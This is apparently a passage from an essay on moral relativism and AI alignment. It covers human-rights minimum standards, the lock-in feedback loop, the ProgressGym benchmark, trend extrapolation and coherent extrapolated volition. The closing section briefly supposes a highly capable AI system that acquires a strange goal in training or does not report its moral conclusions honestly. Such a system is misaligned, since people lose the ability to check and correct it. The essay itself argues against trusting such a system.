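An American company that applies its own limits in every country invites the objection that Herskovits made to the Universal Declaration in 1947. Developers could answer by adopting minimum standards that many countries have already accepted. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Iason Gabriel proposed this in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They objected that researchers often assumed a consensus about values that does not exist in a pluralistic world. They argued that people across cultures recognise human rights as values, and that these rights direct attention to who suffers harm and how to prevent it.

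The history of the Universal Declaration supports both sides. In 1948 no country voted against it and eight abstained, but much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because of the article on marriage, which requires the free and full consent of both spouses. South Africa, whose new government was introducing apartheid, also abstained. But Shaista Ikramullah, a delegate from Pakistan, was one of the marriage article's strongest advocates and saw it as a way to combat child and forced marriage. A chatbot that told the girl she was free to refuse would be relying on a principle that women from outside the West fought for.

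*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a two-layer system that learns its own floor. The universal layer would learn a moral threshold from ethical theories and from cases in which following a theory or principle leads to a clearly indefensible result. The local layer would add cultural or institutional priorities compatible with this threshold, and would learn how much weight to give each consideration in context. Yaacov explicitly rejects relativism, and the structure resembles Wong's combination of universal constraints and local criteria. But someone has to choose the cases, and if the Harbour's creditors chose them, the threshold would probably permit their practice.

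Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would divide this authority among many centres of oversight instead of giving it to one "moral chokepoint". They want AI systems to support human flourishing as users and communities understand it. They reject both paternalism and a "naïve moral relativism" in which a system satisfies people's preferences whether or not they are appropriate. On their view, a system may hold people to their own deeper goals if those people consent, but nobody else may impose such goals on them.

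This works well when a community and its members agree, but the girl's community might choose a chatbot that urges daughters to obey, while she wants one that will listen to her. The developer then either adopts a floor by putting her consent above the community's choice or lets the community impose its goals on her.

Some limit on deference is hard to avoid, because the reasons for deferring depend on one. A society's norms have a claim to legitimacy only if people have had some chance to contest them, so a system that helps a government persecute its critics weakens the case for deferring to that government. If anyone may be wrong, including local majorities, people need to be free to point out mistakes. And if it is dangerous for a few people to have too much influence, that applies to governments as well as companies. Anyone who defends deference for these reasons should accept limits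 on a system's help with persecution, mass surveillance and the silencing of dissent, and should want it to give people in danger the information they need.

These limits are not imperialist in the sense that worried Herskovits, because they protect people's ability to shape their own society's norms. That defense doesn't cover a liberal developer's views on premarital sex, blasphemy or the roles of husbands and wives. A company that added those views to the floor would need a separate moral argument, and its critics abroad would have a much stronger complaint. Protection from forced marriage has a stronger case, because someone who cannot refuse a husband has little chance to contest anything else. But a society could have free elections and a free press while some families still forced their daughters to marry, so this protection also rests on a direct moral judgment about what parents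 may do to a child.

A company can also choose good limits without having the authority to set them for everyone. OpenAI wrote its own red lines and can rewrite them. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Model Spec, but the company does not have to act on the answers. An international body would have a better claim to set minimum limits, though some of its members would be governments that persecute their critics.

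## Can an AI system be built to track moral progress?

A company that trains a chatbot on people's present judgments also trains it on their mistakes. A chatbot built in the Harbour before Hanne's campaign would have learned that creditors may take a dead debtor's children. Fishermen who asked its advice would have heard their own opinion from a seemingly independent source, and might have become more confident in it. If the company then trained the next version on what those fishermen wrote, the practice would have seemed even better supported. Some researchers worry that this cycle, repeated across a chatbot's many users, could make present errors very hard to correct.

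### How a feedback loop could entrench an error

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs is dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. In its mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the system what they believe. The system pools these beliefs and reports the result, which the users combine with their own measurements. They treat the report as independent evidence, but it is partly based on what they told the system earlier, so they count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The system then pools these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

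The outcome depends on how much weight the system gives each user's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each user gives the system's report (λ₂). Each round trip multiplies the recirculated evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo outgrows the fresh measurements and the group becomes confident of a false value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the number is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side would push it over. Large populations may still avoid this, because people may give less weight to a source that speaks for millions. The same mathematics applies to people who only talk to one another, so the Harbour could lock itself into a false value without a chatbot.

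The model assumes that there is a true value that a moral code can fail to match. A moral realist can take this value to be the moral truth. Under simple cultural relativism, a locked-in code cannot be mistaken, but a relativist who appeals to a society's fundamental standards can still call lock-in an error.

Qiu and his co-authors also simulated the loop, using a small OpenAI model to play 100 members of the public and an expert. The agents started with opinions from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the expert summarised what the agents believed, and the agents revised their views. On all four topics, opinion ended up near one end of the scale. But the agents were told to consult the expert and saw no new evidence, so the simulation is better evidence of how lock-in could happen than of how likely it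 is.

The researchers analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those concerning morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes when OpenAI replaced one version of a model with another trained on newer human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three such dates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety were lower after version changes, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

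Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops happened. Their measure also tracks the topics people wrote about, not their opinions. Users who all asked about abortion would score as less varied than users who asked about abortion, taxes and prayer, even if the first group completely disagreed about abortion. The findings are weak evidence that anyone's values have already become locked in, but they justify a randomized experiment, which companies with their own chatbots could run by giving users different versions.

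### Learning from nine centuries of text

A year earlier, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had proposed a remedy in *ProgressGym*, the first detailed attempt at progress alignment. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws and other texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model further on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of the past.

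To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions to a model and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. These cover matters such as its willingness to deceive, its loyalty to the group and its view of the universe. The similarity of two models, written "sim" below, is highest when their lists of numbers have the same proportions. An AI system then passes through the centuries in order, learning from each century's model, and faces three tasks:

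- In the following task, it should match the values of the century it has reached. Its score is Σₙ sim(hₙ, aₙ), where hₙ is the historical model of century n and aₙ is the AI system at that point.
- In the prediction task, it should match later values too. Its score is Σₙ Σₘ max(k ≥ m) sim(hₖ, aₙ), which means that for each century m it gets credit for its closest match among that century and all later ones.
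- In the co-evolution task, the AI system also influences a simulated population, pₙ, as chatbots may influence their users. The score has the same form, but with pₙ in place of aₙ, so it measures where the people end up.

The last two scores favour later centuries, because a close match with the twenty-first century can count for all nine values of m, while a close match with the thirteenth can count for only one.

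The researchers tried two kinds of algorithm. A lifelong algorithm retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. An extrapolative algorithm estimates what people will prefer one or more centuries later and trains the system on that estimate. The table gives the scores for direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

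| Algorithm | Following | Prediction | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolative, straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolative, curve, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The lifelong algorithm, which makes no forecasts, did best at prediction. The curve did best at co-evolution, where the system's influence on people matters. With another training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the curve beat the lifelong algorithm at both following and prediction. However, the researchers attribute its surprising success at following to stability. Some of the other runs damaged the model's basic ability to follow instructions. The researchers rightly call the results exploratory, since most of the differences in the table are small.

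The historical models are a bigger weakness. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and it seems to have retained much of that earlier training. When asked how God and the king are related, the thirteenth-century model began an explanation with "In many monarchies", like a modern textbook. The models of different centuries gave very similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some parts of morality have been stable, but they admit that the models reflect historical trends poorly. The training texts are almost entirely in English, and people who could not write, including most of those whom past societies treated worst, left little text to train on.

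### Extrapolating a trend

Suppose three surveys of the Harbour, ten years apart, find that 10%, then 22%, then 40% of adults think it is wrong to take a debtor's children. A lifelong algorithm would train the chatbot on the latest survey, in which most people still accept the practice. An extrapolative algorithm could draw a straight line through the last two results, which gives a forecast for the next survey of

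2 × 40 − 22 = 58%.

Or it could fit a curve to all three results, which allows for the fact that opinion is changing faster:

3 × 40 − 3 × 22 + 10 = 64%.

In both cases the chatbot would side with Hanne about ten years before most of her neighbours did. The same curve gives 94% for the following survey and an impossible 130% for the one after that, so it is useful only over short periods.

Now suppose the Harbour used to condemn the practice and the creditors are successfully campaigning for it. Approval rises from 10% to 22% to 40%. The arithmetic is the same, so the algorithm would train the chatbot to approve of taking children ten years before the majority did. The method forecasts what people will think, but it doesn't show whether they will be right.

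*ProgressGym* applies this arithmetic to one pair of answers at a time. Let +1 mean that a century's model preferred the answer "wrong" to the answer "permissible", and −1 the reverse. If the last two centuries are −1 and +1, the straight line gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, and the algorithm includes "wrong" three times in the training data. Recent changes of mind therefore count for more than settled opinions. The curve can produce stranger results. If people accepted a practice three centuries ago and have rejected it ever since, the values are −1, +1 and +1. By the formula in the paper's main theorem, the forecast for two centuries ahead is

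6 × 1 − 8 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −5.

The algorithm would then train the system quite strongly to accept the practice again, because a curve through those three points has already peaked.

Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the data. If the Harbour's latest survey is wrong by one point, the straight-line forecast is wrong by two, and the curve's forecast for two surveys ahead is wrong by six. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines a similar problem in individuals, whose moral judgments may change because they have thought more about a question or because they are tired. Alignment methods should follow only the changes that come from further thought, but the two kinds can look alike in the data. In the study, models trained on people's judgments became less accurate over time for the people whose answers were unstable.

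Extrapolating a trend also cannot produce an idea that nobody has had yet. A forecast made in 1900 from the moral concepts of the time would not have included the concept of sexual harassment. Qiu and colleagues call this a foundational challenge because new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress. They suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy. They also set up a public leaderboard for better algorithms. Laukkonen and colleagues have since mentioned learning the directions of possible moral progress as one goal for tests of whether AI helps people flourish.

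### What would the target be?

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. But they score prediction and co-evolution as if later values were better. The last century in the data is our own, so a system does well on these tasks largely by having values like ours. An appraiser relativist who judges the past by present standards measures progress the same way and faces the same problem. If foot-binding had spread to the whole world, a system would have scored higher on the benchmark for predicting it.

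For a realist, the target is moral truth, but developers have no dataset that labels moral truths and can collect only people's judgments about them. They could give more weight to judgments that are consistent, well informed and stable on reflection, which a realist may hope are more often true. Even these judgments are only evidence of the moral truth, and they can mislead developers in ways that nobody notices.

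On a functional account such as Wong's or Kitcher's, a moral change is progress if it helps people cooperate, respond to one another's needs or act on their own aims. Some of this can be measured, so a developer could train a system to favour norms under which fewer people suffer violence, or more people can leave a marriage or an employer. This target depends less on majority opinion than the others, but the developer has to choose the indicators and their weights. In a Chinese village in 1800, foot-binding would have scored well on an index that included marriage rates and badly on one that included whether women could walk. Lu (2026) also notes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that a system tracking indicators of well-being may miss part of what people mean by "good".

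The easiest thing to train an AI system on is what a society now accepts, which is also the target that simple cultural relativism provides. Training on it creates the risk of lock-in. A relativist could instead train a system on the society's fundamental standards and reward it for applying them consistently. Such a system might agree with Hanne from the start, but each generation that accepts the creditors' practice would add more examples of it to the training data.

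### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target for a very powerful AI system that does not depend on where opinion is heading. The system would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he defined as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be and had grown up farther together. It would act on these wishes where they agree. In the Harbour, it would have to work out what people would want if they knew what life on the boats does to a child and had time to think about it. It might therefore support Hanne when she was still alone, even though no survey trend would justify doing so.

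The system would have no data on what these wiser people want, so it would have to predict their wishes, and the prediction would depend on how it imagines people becoming wiser. A creditor who learns more about the children may pity them, but one who only thinks faster may find a better defence of the practice.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. They imagine that an atheist had built it instead and consider what they could say to stop the atheist from imposing atheism. They conclude that they should not impose their religion either. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people share any such hidden goal. They object to the story's assumption that moral disputes come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's better selves would reject.

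Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think the evidence favours replacing the convergence axiom, because some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time. They also fear that a search for the one correct set of values will lead to coercion, since it treats anyone who does not fit as mistaken.

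Defenders of Yudkowsky's proposal can reply that it already allows for lasting disagreement. If people's improved wishes conflict, the system has no coherent wish to act on and should leave the matter alone. This answers part of the objection, but someone has to decide how much agreement is enough, and people who lose by that decision cannot check a forecast of what their wiser selves would want.

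Leibo and colleagues prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours, rather than as seeing something true and deep more clearly. On this view, a society makes progress when it finds better ways for people who disagree to live together. AI systems would keep adapting to approval and disapproval, communities would customise the systems they use, and many overlapping authorities would share control.

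This is a functional target, and it avoids relying on a single theory of value, but it is less helpful to a lone reformer. If most people in the Harbour disapprove when a chatbot helps Hanne, a chatbot that adapts to disapproval will learn to stop. Shared control could let her chapel run a chatbot that helps runaways, but the indebted children have no community with the power to customise one. Leibo and his co-authors accept some wider limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which they defend as practical protections for coexistence rather than as timeless truths.

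### An AI system as a reformer

A system might also reach an unpopular moral view before most people do. A chatbot that had read all the Harbour's laws and letters might be the first to detect that the creditors' practice conflicts with the Harbour's own standards. If its developer forbade it to say anything that most users reject, users would not hear the argument when they most needed it. A chatbot also has no livelihood to lose if its objection angers the neighbours. Stating an objection is also compatible with tolerance.

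The case against letting a system steer opinion is stronger. Hanne has to persuade people one at a time, and their replies test her argument. A chatbot that presses one view on millions of people could change what a society believes before anyone has tested the view properly. The lock-in model applies to new beliefs as much as to old ones, so a mistaken reform could become entrenched just as a mistaken tradition can. In the early twentieth century, for example, many educated people thought of eugenics as a progressive cause, and American states were passing compulsory sterilisation laws. A system trained in 1915 to anticipate moral progress might well have recommended more such laws.

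As a middle course, a developer could aim to protect people's ability to notice and correct their own mistakes. If a common practice met the developer's minimum standards, the chatbot would still give the best case against it when a user asked about it, and would mention the people it harms even if the user had not thought of them. It would label its opinion as an opinion and not repeat it in unrelated conversations. It would help Hanne write her leaflet and help a creditor answer it.

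Developers can also try to weaken the feedback loop itself. In the lock-in model, the problem arises when the system and its users treat their own opinions, repeated back to them, as independent evidence. A company could give less weight to opinions that its own chatbot has probably influenced, and tell users when an answer mainly reflects what other users believe. Qiu and colleagues point out that current methods treat human feedback as something the system cannot influence, so companies would need new methods to do this well.

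Chatbots may not yet be good partners in moral discussion. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares people's conversations with each other to their conversations with chatbots. When people talk to each other, moral content builds up gradually through the middle of the conversation, whereas a chatbot's moral content starts high and stays level whatever the person says. This suggests that training has fixed it in advance. Later GPT models were less morally assertive but no better at adapting to the other speaker as a conversation went on. The amount of moral language is only a rough sign of whether a speaker is listening. Still, if a chatbot cannot respond to objections, its users have less chance of correcting it.

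The middle course favours some values, since it assumes that open argument is good, and the Harbour's elders may disagree. It also relies on people to do the reforming, which may take decades while children work on the boats. It is still safer than a system that pushes its own reforms, because people keep the means to undo mistakes they discover later.

### If human and machine ethics diverge

All these proposals start from human values, even if they improve on them. Lu considers what would happen if an AI system developed its own ethics, meaning that it worked out moral principles for itself, intended to act on them and revised them on reflection. Human and machine ethics might converge, because both could test their judgments against reasons and counterexamples. But a system far more capable than people might reach conclusions that most of them find alien or incomprehensible.

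A relativist can describe this as a clash between two moral cultures. Lu thinks this description doesn't justify the machine's judgments from a human point of view. Relativists often refuse to fault people in other cultures because they themselves would probably have thought the same if they had grown up there, but nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligent machine. Lu adds that relativism doesn't help people decide what to do if the disagreement threatens human survival.

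The first criticism applies only to relativists who rely on that thought experiment. The second is too strong, because an appraiser relativist can judge the machine by human standards and conclude that people should resist it, as Harman would resist his invaders from outer space. But relativists cannot say that the machine has made a moral mistake by any standard it has reason to share.

Realism creates the opposite difficulty, because it seems to give people a reason to obey the machine. If there are objective moral facts and the machine reasons far better than people do, it is more likely to discover them. Lu objects that this could lead people to rely on it even when its goals endanger them. A realist does not have to conclude that people should obey it, because a very capable system may not be trying to find the moral truth or may not report it honestly. People may be unable to tell a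 machine that has discovered a difficult moral truth from one that has acquired a strange goal in training. Hanne was also far ahead of her neighbours, but she could take them to see the children at work. If a system could offer people nothing they could check, even a realist would have good reason not to let it act on its conclusions.
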